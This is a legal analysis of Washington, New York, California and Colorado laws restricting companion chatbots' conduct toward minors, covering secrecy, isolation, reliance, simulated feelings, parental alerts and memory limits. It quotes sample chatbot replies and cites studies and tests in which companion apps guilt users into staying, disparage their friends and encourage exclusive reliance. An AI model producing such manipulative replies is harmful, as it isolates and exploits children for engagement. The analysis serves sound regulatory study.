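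The answer would look different if the chatbot added, "Until then, you have me." A human friend might mean that kindly, but from a chatbot it connects the secret to a continuing emotional relationship, which is the pattern Washington's list describes.

### Keeping a confidence and staying silent

Children often ask a listener not to tell anyone. A chatbot that replies "I won't tell your mum" agrees to keep a secret without urging the child to do the same, and none of the three clauses clearly forbids that. "Let's keep this between us" is different because it asks the child to keep the secret too.

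A chatbot that promises a child complete secrecy may be making a false promise, because the operator stores the chats and may alert a parent in some circumstances. Adam's Law requires operators to warn a child whose account is linked to a parent's that the parent may be notified about potential risks to the child's safety or well-being. A promise of complete secrecy would contradict that warning. The chatbot could more honestly say that it does not pass on ordinary conversations but that a parent may be told if the child seems to be in danger.

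A larger gap is that all three laws leave out a chatbot that merely fails to suggest getting help. Their verbs ("encouraging", "discouraging", "instructing") describe active conduct, not omissions. If a boy wrote every evening for a month about being bullied, and the chatbot sympathised each time without once suggesting that he tell a teacher, it would not have discouraged him from doing anything. In their complaint, the Raines also allege an omission of this kind. They say that when Adam first wrote about feeling numb and lonely, in late 2024, ChatGPT offered to explore his feelings further and did not suggest a mental health professional.

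Other duties fill part of the gap. Crisis protocols require a referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and Washington's also covers eating disorders. In California, operators must assess the risk of severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological harm to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and take measures that reasonably mitigate the risks they find. If an operator's evaluations showed that its chatbot listened to bullied children for weeks without suggesting they talk to an adult, the operator might have to change the chatbot under that duty. The boy in the example would have a weaker claim himself, because children's right to sue does not cover the risk-assessment provisions.

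A rule that required chatbots to make a referral in every sad conversation would probably do harm, because children who get the same paragraph about trusted adults each time they mention a bad day will learn to skip it. A duty triggered by persistent or serious problems, such as repeated reports of bullying, would be more useful but harder to write.

### Who counts as an appropriate adult

California and New York both use the phrase "appropriate adult" without defining it. A parent, teacher or school nurse will usually qualify, but it is unclear whether a 19-year-old brother, a friend's mother or a parent who lost custody does. It is also unclear whose judgement counts. A girl may write that her parents "would kill me" if they knew she had failed an exam, and a chatbot has to treat this as either a figure of speech or a reason to suggest someone else.

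Under a workable reading, the test would be whether a sensible person, knowing only what the chatbot had been told, would expect the adult to help the child and not harm them. This would protect an operator whose chatbot suggested that a child turn to a father who later proved violent, if nothing in the conversation had suggested he was. It would also prevent a chatbot from ruling out a parent just because a teenager had quarrelled with them.

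Washington's term "trusted adults" can be read to depend on the child's trust rather than the adult's fitness. A coach who is grooming a boy may be the adult he trusts most. A chatbot that warned the boy to stop confiding in the coach would help protect him, and in California and New York the coach is plainly not an appropriate adult. In Washington, the same warning could literally count as encouraging a minor to withhold information from a trusted adult.

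The two states also differ in that New York refers to "licensed" professionals and California to "qualified" ones. A trained volunteer on a crisis line may be qualified without holding a licence. In New York, the volunteer would have to count as an appropriate adult to be covered, which seems likely, but the text doesn't settle this either.

### Telling the parents

Parental notification counters secrecy because the operator tells a parent something the child has not. Claims Journal reported that after the Raines sued, OpenAI announced parental controls that include alerts when the system determines that a teenager may be in distress. Adam's Law makes notification a limited part of California's crisis rules. Neither S9051B nor HB 2225 requires operators to notify parents.

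The California duty begins when an operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm. If the child's account is linked to a parent's, the operator can meet the duty by notifying the parent as soon as practicable and telling the child that it is doing so. It can also meet the duty by giving the child a direct connection to the 988 crisis line or an equivalent service. An operator that always chooses the crisis line need not alert a parent at this stage, even when the accounts are linked.

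Under a separate provision, if the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable, unless it has already done so. It must also preserve the relevant records for at least three years.

The first provision has an exception for danger at home. An operator may choose to notify a parent only if the notification "does not risk a threat of serious harm to the child". If a boy has written that his father beats him when he shows weakness, the operator should use the crisis line instead. The provision on serious self-harm lacks this exception. Read literally, it requires an operator to notify a parent even if the child named that parent as the reason for the self-harm. The phrase "if practicable" might let the operator avoid this, and the reference to "a parent" might let it contact the other parent,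 but repeating the exception would have been simpler.

The exception also covers only serious harm. A gay teenager whose suicidal messages mention his sexuality might face no violence at home but still lose control over when his family finds out that he is gay. The act doesn't specify what an alert must contain, so an operator can reduce this problem by telling the parent that the child may be in immediate danger without sharing the conversation. That gives the parent enough to act on. Parents may still be able to get the conversation, because the act preserves their ability to request a child's personal information to the extent California's general privacy law allows.

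The main argument against notification is that it deters disclosure. A teenager who expects an alert may stop mentioning suicide, or may move to a chatbot that never sends one, and then neither the parents nor the crisis line will hear anything. California's required warning to children could make this worse. The warning is that a parent may be notified about "potential risks" to a child's safety or well-being, but the duty to notify covers only imminent threats of suicide or self-harm, so some children will expect far more reporting than the law requires.

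Children can avoid alerts by not linking their account to a parent's, but without a link, the default limits on memory and time cannot be changed. A teenager who wants longer sessions therefore has to accept the possibility of an alert.

The deterrence argument is plausible, but it is a better reason to keep the threshold for alerts high than to have no alerts. When a child is in immediate danger, a parent in the next room can do things that a helpline cannot, and the Raines say they learned of their son's conversations only by searching his devices after he died. Operators could measure how many children would fall silent, for example by comparing how often teenagers disclose suicidal thoughts before and after they see the warning. A drop would not prove that fewer of them were suicidal, and it would give the operator reason to narrow the warning's wording as far as the act permits.

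## Promoting isolation and exclusive reliance on the chatbot

A chatbot promotes isolation if it urges a child to withdraw from her family, her friends or people in general. It encourages exclusive reliance if it urges her to turn to it instead of people for emotional support. It can do either without asking her to hide anything. One message can do both ("Forget them, you've got me"), but "You're better off spending the summer alone" promotes isolation without offering the chatbot as a replacement. And if a chatbot keeps telling a girl that it listens better than her friends, she may stop confiding in them even though she still sees them every day.

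Ordinary emotional support promotes neither isolation nor exclusive reliance on the chatbot. If a boy writes that he wasn't picked for the team and the chatbot answers that this must hurt, the reply gives him some comfort without affecting his friendships. In the findings that open HB 2225, the Washington State Legislature lists "accessible emotional support" among the possible benefits of companion chatbots, so a court is unlikely to read that law as a ban on comforting children.

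### How four states word the rule

Washington requires reasonable measures against outputs "designed to promote isolation from family or friends" or "exclusive reliance on the AI companion chatbot for emotional support". New York prohibits features that generate encouragement "to self-isolate" in clause (j), which also covers secrecy. Colorado requires reasonable measures to prevent responses that simulate "isolation from real-world supports". California requires reasonable measures against "encouraging reliance on the companion chatbot for emotional support" and does not mention isolation.

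The laws differ on whom the child must be isolated from. Washington's clause names family and friends, so it does not cover a chatbot that talks a boy out of seeing the school counsellor. Colorado's "supports" would include the counsellor. They would also include a teenager's closest friends in an online gaming group if a court took "real-world" to mean human, but not if it took the term to mean offline. New York's clause names nobody, but "self-isolate" suggests withdrawing from people in general, so the clause may not cover advice to drop one friend or stop speaking to one parent.

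They also differ on reliance. Suppose a chatbot tells a girl, "When you feel low, come to me first, then talk to your mum." This encourages her to rely on the chatbot, but not exclusively. California's clause covers the message. Washington's clause on exclusive reliance does not. But the same list also includes prompting a user to return for emotional support, which probably covers it. New York's clause (j) does not cover reliance, though a prosecutor could argue that the message implies a personal relationship, which a separate clause forbids. The New York State Senate's text also lets the attorney general add to its list of features that simulate companionship, so regulations could cover reliance.

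California's clause lacks the word "exclusive", so a prosecutor does not have to show that the chatbot discouraged the child from turning to anyone else. But the clause may also cover helpful offers. For example, a boy waiting three months for a counselling appointment might benefit from a chatbot that offers to do a breathing exercise with him each evening, and that offer arguably encourages him to rely on it for emotional support.

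California's omission of isolation is harder to explain. When the legislature passed SB 1119, the bill's three authors said in a press release, the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, that it covers manipulative outputs that "promote isolation from friends and family". None of the 14 items in the enacted list, as GovBuddy reproduces it, contains those words. They may have meant that reliance on a chatbot leads to isolation, which is plausible. But a chatbot can also tell a girl, "Quit the drama club, those people are fake," without inviting her to rely on it, claiming a special bond or discouraging her from sharing a health or safety concern. No item on the list clearly covers that message, and a court would probably give a press release little weight against the text. An operator might still have to address such messages under its separate duty to assess and mitigate severe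 psychological harm.

### What it means to simulate isolation

Colorado's verb, "simulate," causes a different problem. Read literally, it covers a chatbot that pretends to be isolated itself ("I have nobody else to talk to") but not one that says "your friends are no good for you."

In April, the House version of the bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026), gave three examples: claiming to be human or sentient, making romantic or sexual innuendo, and role-playing a romance between an adult and a minor. None concerns isolation, perhaps because legislators added the word late. The summary of the bill as introduced and the legislature's summary of the enacted act mention only emotional dependence, although the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's final fiscal note includes isolation.

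The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) quotes the enacted clause with isolation in it and gives it a more sensible meaning. When the department judges whether an operator took reasonable measures, it would consider whether the operator had tested its safeguards in realistic scenarios involving minors. The behaviour to test for includes:

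- encouraging a minor to withdraw from "parents, guardians, or trusted adults";
- encouraging a minor to put conversations with the chatbot ahead of real-world supports;
- presenting the chatbot as the child's "primary, exclusive, or preferred relationship".

In one place the draft has "stimulates" where the act has "simulates". This is probably a slip, but "stimulates" is the better word.

The word "preferred" makes the draft broader than Washington's clause. A chatbot that told a boy, "It's great that you have other friends, but I'm your best one," would be presenting itself as the relationship he should prefer without asking for exclusive reliance. The list is only guidance on how the department would assess an operator's precautions, and the final rules may differ from the August text.

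### Whose design counts

Washington's clause covers only outputs "designed to" promote isolation or exclusive reliance. Nobody at the company writes the individual outputs, so it is unclear who or what must have designed them for the clause to apply.

On one reading, the phrase refers to the company's intent. A prosecutor would need evidence such as an internal memo, or written instructions telling a character to act jealous whenever the user mentions friends. Few companies will have set out to isolate children, so the clause would rarely apply. This reading is also a poor fit for characters that users create, since a teenager, rather than the operator, might design a possessive best friend who hates all her other friends.

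The phrase could instead refer to what developers trained or tuned the system to do. Suppose a company tunes its model to produce longer conversations, and this training leads the model to disparage a child's friends because doing so keeps her talking. The design process would then have produced the isolating replies, even though nobody wanted them. But the company could answer that it optimised for time spent, not isolation. Washington's item on excessive praise leaves less room for this answer, because it covers praise designed to "prolong use" as well as praise designed to foster attachment. The item on isolation has no equivalent wording about prolonging use.

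A third possibility is to judge the sentence by its apparent aim. "You don't need your friends" seems intended to push a child away from them, whatever the company wanted and however the model learned to produce it. This seems the best reading, because the clause refers to "outputs", and an operator can look for isolating sentences in its chatbot's replies far more easily than a prosecutor can prove a motive. It does not make the word "designed" redundant, even though legislators could have written "outputs that promote isolation". The word excludes advice that keeps a child from friends only as a side effect, such as telling a boy to stay in and revise the night before an exam.

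Of the eight items on Washington's list, only those on praise, on isolation and reliance, and on taking breaks contain the phrase "designed to". The item on withholding information from parents does not. A court may infer that legislators wanted the phrase to add a requirement. It would then be easier to prosecute a company over a chatbot that tells a child "don't tell your mum" than over one that says "you don't need your mum". *Controlling Companion Chatbots*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, omits the phrase from its summary of the isolation item, while Hunton's summary includes it. A company that relied on the Fisher Phillips summary might take more care than the law requires.

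In February 2026, before the bill passed, the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, warned legislators in *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) that undefined terms such as praise "designed to foster emotional attachment" would lead to litigation over tone, context and intent. It preferred rules about concrete product features and proposed a defence for operators that disclosed the chatbot was AI and had a crisis protocol. That defence would not have helped much here, because it did not cover violations of the provisions on sexual content and manipulative techniques.

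Colorado's regulators have proposed how to interpret similar words in their own law, which exempts some school tools and software features unless they are designed to simulate companionship or encourage emotional dependence. Under the August draft, the Colorado Department of Law would look at the product and how the company built it, including whether users can give the chatbot a name or a backstory, whether it recalls past conversations, and whether its training "failed to address" sycophantic behaviour. Failing to fix a behaviour could therefore count as designing it. The draft would not bind a court in Washington, and its approach suits a whole product better than a single reply, but it shows that a regulator can define "designed to" without having to prove what anyone intended.

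New York's law raises a smaller version of the same question. It prohibits "design features" that generate the listed outputs, so an operator might argue that one stray message is a malfunction, not a feature. But the law applies if a feature generates such an output "at any point" in an interaction, which weakens the argument. The model's ability to produce free text, which generated the message, is also a feature of the product.

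### Six replies under four laws

Suppose a 14-year-old tells a chatbot about trouble with her friends, and the operator knows her age. The table classifies six replies she might receive. Washington's outputs are judged by their apparent aim, and Colorado's clause is interpreted in light of the August draft. Outside New York, "covered" means the operator must take reasonable measures against such a reply, so one such reply might not break the law.

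| Reply | Washington | New York | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm always here for you." | Unclear: not exclusive, but may prompt her to return for support | Outside clause (j), but probably covered as implying a personal relationship | Probably permitted: makes no comparison with people | Unclear: may encourage reliance |
| "Your friends don't understand you as I do." | Probably covered: places the chatbot above her friends | Unclear under clause (j), because it doesn't urge her to do anything; probably covered as implying a personal relationship | Covered: implies a unique ability to understand her | Probably covered by the clause on special understanding |
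| "You don't need anyone but me." | Covered: exclusive reliance | Probably covered: encourages self-isolation | Covered: presents an exclusive relationship | Probably covered: encourages reliance, if they are discussing her feelings |
| "Skip the party. You're better off without those girls." | Probably covered: isolation from friends | Unclear: missing one party may not be self-isolation | Unclear: friends are probably supports, but the draft's item on withdrawal names only adults | Probably permitted: does not encourage reliance on the chatbot |
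| "A friend who hits you isn't safe. You can stop seeing him, and a teacher can help." | Probably permitted: aims at her safety | Probably permitted: leaving one friend isn't self-isolation | Probably permitted: an abuser isn't a support, and a teacher is | Permitted: information about abuse |
| "That sounds painful. Anyone would be upset." | Permitted: doesn't promote isolation or reliance | Permitted: responds directly to what she wrote | Permitted as a single reply | Permitted: comforts her without encouraging reliance |

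"You don't need anyone but me" is the only statement that an isolation or reliance clause covers, or probably covers, in all four states. The comparison with her friends is probably covered in all four states too, but in New York and California that depends mainly on clauses about the chatbot's supposed bond with the child.

California's list is weaker for leaving out isolation. It seems to permit the reply about the party, a plain attempt to separate a girl from her friends, because the chatbot doesn't offer itself in their place. An operator in Washington could similarly argue that the advice doesn't prolong an emotional relationship with the chatbot, since a girl who stays at home might spend the evening reading. That defence would be weaker if the chatbot had also suggested that they talk all night.

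"I'm always here for you" is hard to judge because its meaning depends on what came before. If the girl has just written that she is seeing her therapist tomorrow, the sentence offers support in addition to the therapist's. If she has asked whether she should ring her sister, it suggests that she doesn't need to. None of the four laws specifies how much of the conversation a court should consider. If courts judged the sentence alone, operators could comply more simply by blocking certain phrases, but this approach would penalise harmless uses and miss isolating messages with unfamiliar wording.

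### When leaving a friend is good advice

Advice to end a relationship can protect a child. If a boyfriend forbids a girl to see her friends, a chatbot that helps her leave him reduces her isolation, even though it literally urges her to withdraw from someone close. California's saving clause for information about abuse gives the chatbot's operator some protection in such a case. Washington's and New York's laws have no equivalent, so operators there have to rely on a sensible reading of "isolation".

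The harder problem is that the chatbot has only the child's side of the story. Suppose a girl writes that her friend Maya is "toxic", and the only example she gives is that Maya keeps telling her to put her phone away. A chatbot trained to agree with users may tell her that she deserves better friends. That would be good advice if Maya were violent, but here it would separate the girl from someone who may have noticed that she spends too much time with the chatbot.

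None of the texts explains how to tell these cases apart. One could also apply the test suggested for an appropriate adult, and ask whether the facts the child gave would lead a sensible person to advise distance. Maya's remarks about the phone would not. Operators could also train a chatbot to ask what happened before it judges a friend, which would help the child whether or not the friend was at fault.

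### Comfort that never mentions anyone else

The last reply in the table is kind, and no legislature should want to ban it. But suppose the girl receives a similar one every evening for three months. The chatbot never criticises her friends or asks her to come back, but she gradually stops telling anyone else how she feels. By the end she relies on it exclusively, although no single output encouraged her to.

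The laws deal poorly with this, as they do with a chatbot that never suggests getting help, because each output is harmless. A prosecutor in Washington could argue that the replies taken together were designed to promote exclusive reliance, but would have to show that aim from the pattern because no single sentence reveals it. Colorado's August draft at least requires operators to explain in their annual reports how their protections for minors account for risks that accumulate over time. The attorney general could then see whether an operator had considered the problem, but the draft sets no limit on such conversations.

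### Should a chatbot have to direct children towards people?

Legislators could close this gap by requiring chatbots to direct children towards people. A student advocate named Khong gave a reason for doing so in an interview with The Denver Gazette about Colorado's bill. Khong said that use of AI can start with academic stress and lead to emotional reliance, and that a young person who had begun to rely on it would probably find it harder to reach out to friends or family. If that is right, the children who most need a push towards other people are the least likely to look for them unprompted. (Whether chatbots actually have this effect is a question for the research on displacement.)

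None of the four laws imposes a general duty of this kind. Crisis protocols in Washington, Colorado and California require referrals when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, but not when a child is merely lonely. New York's S9051B leaves referrals to the state's 2025 companion law. California also requires "protective design features" related to the risks an operator has identified. If an operator's assessment found that its chatbot was replacing children's friends, the operator might have to add suggestions to turn to other people, but the act doesn't specify them.

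Colorado's August draft comes closer. In deciding whether a service is designed to encourage emotional dependence, the department would consider whether it has safeguards such as "prompts encouraging engagement with real-world supports", and whether the operator tests that they work. Such safeguards would help operators seeking an exemption. A school's maths tutor that responds to "I hate lunchtimes, nobody sits with me" by suggesting the pupil talk to a teacher would have a stronger claim to an exemption than one that offers to keep the pupil company. But this part of the draft gives operators no incentive to add safeguards to companion apps that cannot qualify for an exemption.

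New York's law may even discourage such suggestions. Clause (e) prohibits unprompted questions about a user's emotions that go beyond a direct response, so an operator might hesitate to let its chatbot ask a quiet pupil whether she has anyone to talk to. Clause (f) prohibits using personal matters from an earlier session, so a chatbot could not remind a girl that last week she said her aunt was easy to talk to, although that would be much more useful than advice to find "a trusted adult". California also turns off memory by default but exempts information needed to ensure a child's safety.

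The main objection to a duty is that constant redirection can feel like rejection. If a boy writes at midnight that everyone at school hates him and the chatbot tells him to talk to a friend, he may conclude that it wants to be rid of him too. The advice is worse for a child who has already reached out to someone without success, as Adam Raine had, according to OpenAI's filing, because the chatbot is repeating advice that failed without asking what happened last time.

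That is a strong argument against a fixed message in every sad conversation, but a weaker one against directing children towards people at all. A chatbot can respond to what the boy wrote before it mentions anyone else. It can ask whether there is one person at school he minds less than the others, or help him write the text he has been putting off. A child is less likely to take that as a dismissal, because the chatbot is still helping him decide whom to approach. If he says there is nobody, it can suggest a helpline or a club and keep talking to him.

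A law requiring a set number of referrals would be easy to enforce but would probably produce the fixed message. A duty triggered by persistent distress, like the one suggested for repeated reports of bullying, would work better if operators had to show that their chatbot's suggestions help children contact someone. It would also need an exception to the limits on memory, since a chatbot that keeps no record of earlier conversations cannot detect that a boy is saying for the tenth evening that he ate lunch alone.

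## Simulated feelings, special relationships and guilt about leaving

Suppose a girl tells a chatbot that she is going to a friend's house, and it replies, "Have fun. I'll just be here on my own." The reply may make her feel guilty about going, but the clauses on secrecy, isolation and reliance probably don't cover it, because the chatbot hasn't urged her to keep a secret, stay at home or rely on it.

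Legislators have restricted simulated attachment, in which a chatbot presents itself as having feelings for the user or a special bond with them. In its findings for HB 2225, the Washington State Legislature says that chatbots, unlike social media and video games, are "uniquely capable of imitating empathy, affection, or intimacy". The technology consultant Markus Brinsa reports in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (2026) that the sponsor's memo for New York's S9051B describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users discard them and instil guilt to prolong use. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column for privacy professionals, describes chatbot bills as an attempt "to determine the contours of a healthy synthetic relationship".

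### From a chatbot's feelings to a child's friendships

As a way of protecting children's relationships with people, these clauses depend on an argument with three premises:

1. Children attribute feelings to a chatbot that appears to have them.
2. Children who perceive such feelings come to feel that they owe the chatbot something, such as company or loyalty.
3. This sense of obligation draws time and trust away from people.

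Some of the best evidence that children attribute feelings to machines predates today's chatbots. In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (2012), the psychologist Peter Kahn and colleagues had 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 spend 15 minutes with a humanoid robot. An experimenter then interrupted the robot's turn in a game and put it in a closet, despite its objections. In interviews afterwards, most of the children said the robot had feelings and could be a friend. The 15-year-olds held such views less strongly than the younger children, though more than half still saw the robot as a social being with a mind.

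A text chatbot has no body that anyone could shut in a closet, but it can talk with a child every night for months. The age difference matters more, because the best-known lawsuits concern teenagers, who seem less inclined to believe that a machine has feelings. But the argument may hold even if they don't firmly believe this. A 15-year-old could know that a chatbot is software and still feel rude closing the app while it is pleading.

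Some evidence suggests that people feel obligations toward a machine when they think it has feelings. The children in Kahn's study thought that the robot deserved fair treatment and that nobody should harm it psychologically, although they also thought people could buy and sell it. In *Too Human and Not Human Enough* (2022), Linnea Laestadius and colleagues analysed 582 posts about mental health from an online forum for Replika users. Some users felt that the chatbot had its own needs and emotions, which they had to attend to. The study does not establish how common this is, and people who post on such a forum are probably more attached than most users. It also did not focus on children.

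The weakest part of the argument is the claim that feeling obliged to a chatbot leads children to lose friendships. A girl who stays online for ten more minutes because a chatbot seems sad may be taking that time from her friends, or just as well from homework, television or sleep. She can also confide in a chatbot and still tell her sister the same thing. Only research on displacement can establish how often chatbot use replaces contact with other people.

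Legislators can defend many of the clauses without this premise. A company whose chatbot feigns hurt to keep a child talking is deceiving her for its own benefit, which is a reason to forbid the practice even if she sees her friends as much as before. New York's law relies partly on this reason, because clause (g) prohibits features that deceive minors about the chatbot's "mechanical and non-sentient nature".

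### Four groups of clauses

The clauses fall into four groups: claims to have feelings, claims to a special bond, flattery, and pressure to stay or return. The table uses the numbering in the texts from the New York State Senate, GovBuddy and the Washington State Legislature.

| Output | New York | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims of sentience or emotion | (a) being human, alive or subject to human emotions; (c) emotional appeals; (g) deception about being a machine | (vii) being sentient, conscious, capable of emotion or human | Claiming to be human, in a separate provision; no general item on emotion |
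| Claims of a unique bond or understanding | (b) any personal or professional relationship, or a role as an authority figure | (x) romantic interest; (xi) special understanding of the child | (iii) romantic partnership or bonds |
| Flattery | (d) any flattery or sycophancy | (xiii) excessive praise or flattery that is out of proportion | (ii) excessive praise designed to foster attachment or prolong use |
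| Guilt about leaving and prompts to return | No specific clause, but (a) and (c) cover emotional versions | (vi) discouraging breaks or suggesting a need to return frequently; (viii) spending framed as necessary to the relationship | (iv) distress when the user wants to leave; (i) prompts to return for support or companionship; (vii) and (viii), similar to California's (vi) and (viii) |

New York also restricts two ways a chatbot can act like a friend without claiming to be one. Clause (e) covers unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions, and clause (f) covers the use of old personal information. Clause (h) lets the attorney general add to the list.

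New York's wording on emotion is the broadest. California's clause covers "claiming" to be capable of emotion, which fits "I get lonely" better than a written sigh. New York's covers outputs "suggesting" that the chatbot feels human emotions, so it would include the sigh. It also extends to fictional characters. A chatbot may tell a child a story about a sad dragon, but it seems to break the law if it plays the dragon and says how sad it is.

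New York's definition of deception is also unusually protective. It covers outputs with a tendency to deceive minors, including "credulous and unthinking minors", so an operator can't safely argue that a sensible teenager would have seen through the pretence or remembered the notice at the start of the chat. California's existing disclosure rule, by contrast, depends on whether a chatbot would mislead a reasonable person.

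Washington does not restrict most emotional claims by chatbots. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from contradicting the notice that it is artificial and not human, but "I'm only an AI, and I still get lonely" arguably does not contradict it. The statute's list of manipulative engagement techniques is not exhaustive, so a prosecutor could argue that the sentence counts as one, but would then have to show that it caused the chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship.

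California's list has a gap on friendship. Clause (xi) covers claims to understand a child because of a special relationship, such as "I understand you better than anyone, because of what we have." But "You're my best friend" expresses neither understanding nor romantic interest, so no item clearly covers it unless a court reads it as a claim to have emotions. New York's clause (b) clearly covers it.

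The states differ most on flattery. New York has no threshold, so "Great question!" could count. California requires the praise to be excessive and out of proportion, and Washington requires it to be excessive and designed to foster attachment or prolong use. Under either test, a chatbot tutor can congratulate a pupil on finally getting long division right. But the two clauses cover only praise (and, in California, flattery), so they probably miss a chatbot that merely agrees that a girl's friend is "toxic". New York's ban on sycophancy clearly covers that.

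### What companion apps reply to "goodbye"

The best evidence on guilt about leaving comes from Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School, in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). They examined 1,200 farewells, 200 on each of six companion apps, and sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics:

- remarking that the user is leaving too soon;
- suggesting that leaving hurts or neglects the chatbot;
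- pressing the user to answer a question;
- hinting that the user will miss something;
- carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye;
- role-playing physical restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm.

Such replies followed 59% of goodbyes on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The average across these five apps was 37%. There were none on the sixth app, Flourish, which promotes wellbeing, so a company can evidently build a companion that doesn't respond to goodbyes this way.

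The researchers also ran experiments with about 3,300 American adults in all. In the chat experiments, participants talked to a chatbot, said goodbye and received either a manipulative reply or a neutral one. Manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The extra time may be only minutes, since people presumably do very little on an app after a neutral reply. Participants also judged some of the tactics manipulative and said they would be more likely to stop using an app that used them, especially if its replies were needy or coercive. A company that tracked only session length would see the longer sessions immediately but wouldn't notice the lost users until much later.

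Curiosity and anger explained the longer conversations, while enjoyment did not. This complicates the case for the clauses, because neither curiosity nor anger is a sense of obligation. The study shows that clinging replies can keep people talking, but not that they do so mainly by making people feel responsible for the chatbot. The participants were adults, so the study can't show how children would respond. Children may be easier to keep talking than adults, or they may close the app without worrying about being rude.

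Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet on New York's bill, refers legislators to risk assessments the group conducted with Stanford researchers. Their 2025 tests of Character.AI, Nomi and Replika used teenage accounts, which gave reason to treat the users as minors. One tester posing as a teenager told a chatbot that friends thought they talked to it too much. The chatbot replied that the tester shouldn't let other people decide how much the two of them talked.

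A larger test followed in September 2025. Adult researchers for two advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, spent 50 hours talking to 50 Character.AI chatbots through accounts registered to children. They recorded 669 harmful interactions and classed 173 of them as emotional manipulation and addiction. Because the testers were looking for harm, their total is weak evidence of how often children encounter it in ordinary use. The test also took place before Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat. It did not measure how often chatbots try to make children feel guilty for saying goodbye, so the Harvard figures still have no equivalent for minors.

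### A goodbye under three laws

Suppose a girl writes, "I have to go, dinner's ready," and the chatbot answers, "Already? I'll be so lonely." This reply almost exactly matches Washington's item (iv), which lists simulated loneliness that follows a user's wish to end a conversation. In California, the reply probably counts as a claim to be capable of emotion. In New York, it both suggests human emotion and appeals to the girl's emotions.

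Washington's item (iv) covers a remark only if the child's wish to leave prompted it. It does not apply if the chatbot lets the girl go and greets her the next day with "I was so lonely while you were at school." The guilt may keep her from leaving just as effectively, because she will remember the remark the next time she wants to log off. The California and New York clauses apply no matter when the chatbot makes the claim.

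Now suppose the chatbot answers, "Before you go, there's something about the story I haven't told you." It mentions no feelings and no relationship. California's and Washington's items on discouraging breaks may cover it, though an operator in Washington could argue that a cliffhanger does not prolong an *emotional* relationship. None of New York's clauses clearly applies, unless a court counts an appeal to curiosity as an "emotional appeal". Yet curiosity was one of the two things that kept people talking in the Harvard experiments. Because New York's list focuses so heavily on feelings, it restricts "I enjoyed our chat" more clearly than a cliffhanger that may keep a child talking for longer.

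Prompts to return raise the opposite problem, because some are useful. A language tutor might tell a boy that he needs to practise his verbs every day. If the tutor counts as a companion chatbot, California's clause (vi) seems to cover this advice, since it applies to any suggestion that the child "needs to return frequently". Washington's version uses nearly the same words, but it appears in a list of techniques that create or prolong an emotional relationship, so it is much less likely to cover verb practice.

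### "I'm proud of you for telling me that"

The Future of Privacy Forum uses the sentence "I'm proud of you for telling me that" to show how hard New York's law may be to apply. According to Brinsa, the group's post *Back in the Chat* asks whether a chatbot that says this to a child is encouraging the child or engaging in prohibited flattery.

If the child has just said she is being bullied, the sentence is hardly flattery, because telling someone was difficult and she deserves the praise. The word "proud" is a greater problem for the operator. Pride is a human emotion, so the sentence seems to fall under clause (a). It may also imply a personal relationship under clause (b), because people are usually proud of those they have some connection with.

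California probably permits the sentence because the praise is proportionate and "I'm proud of you" is a common way to encourage someone, although a strict reader could treat it as a claim that the chatbot is capable of emotion. Washington permits it unless the praise is excessive and designed to foster attachment or prolong use.

A chatbot in New York could instead say, "It takes courage to tell someone about this." That sentence still encourages the child and gives them the credit, without claiming a feeling. Little seems to be lost by complying in this case, though some children will find the second version colder. If courts interpret clause (a) literally, developers would also have to remove expressions such as "I'm happy to help" and "I'm so sorry", which people use without reporting an emotion.

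Clause (e) is harder to work around. Brinsa imagines a study assistant that acknowledges an assignment is frustrating when the pupil hasn't said so. The remark is considerate, but it may count as content about her emotions that goes beyond a direct response to what she wrote. If she types only "I've done this question four times", a good tutor would notice her frustration, but it is unclear whether New York allows a chatbot tutor to mention it.

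According to Brinsa, the Future of Privacy Forum also points out that New York's 2025 law defines an AI companion partly by its unprompted emotional questions, which the new law lists as unsafe. The new law also restricts the use of much of what such a companion would retain. A product that fits the 2025 definition could therefore hardly serve a child lawfully in 2027.

### A peanut allergy and the limits on memory

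A chatbot that asks a child "How did the maths test go?" seems to have been thinking about the child, even though the question makes no claim about feelings or friendship. Legislators therefore treat memory as part of simulated attachment, although remembering is also one of the most useful things an assistant can do.

New York's clause (f) restricts the use of information about a user's health or well-being, or about "matters personal to the user", if the chatbot acquired it from the user more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. If a boy mentions his parents' divorce at noon, closes the app and starts a new session at one o'clock, the chatbot may not bring up the divorce. The law does not define a session, as Brinsa notes, so an operator might treat one endless thread as a single session, but the twelve-hour limit would still apply. The clause does not stop operators from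 storing old conversations.

The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example, which Brinsa also reports, of a child who tells a chatbot about a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The allergy is health information from an earlier session, and clause (f) has no exception for safety. Read literally, the clause forbids the chatbot to use that information, even to warn the child.

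The chatbot could still protect her in other ways. Without remembering anything about her, it could warn everyone who asks about the bar that it contains peanuts and is dangerous for people with an allergy. It could also ask whether she has any allergies, since clause (e) restricts only questions and remarks about emotions. A parent might be able to record the allergy in the account's settings, because the clause covers only information acquired "from the user".

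These solutions work because peanuts are a well-known danger, but they don't help when a question looks harmless without the history. Suppose a boy writes on Monday that he wants to die, and on Tuesday asks how to give his games console to a friend for good. Giving away valued possessions can be a warning sign of suicide, but the chatbot may not recognise it without using Monday's message. S9051B leaves the 2025 companion law and its crisis protocol in force, so an operator could argue that the protocol may use earlier sessions. But the 2025 law covers fewer chatbots, and neither text covers how the two rules fit together. The attorney general could define "session" by regulation, but would find it harder to add a safety exception to a prohibition that has none.

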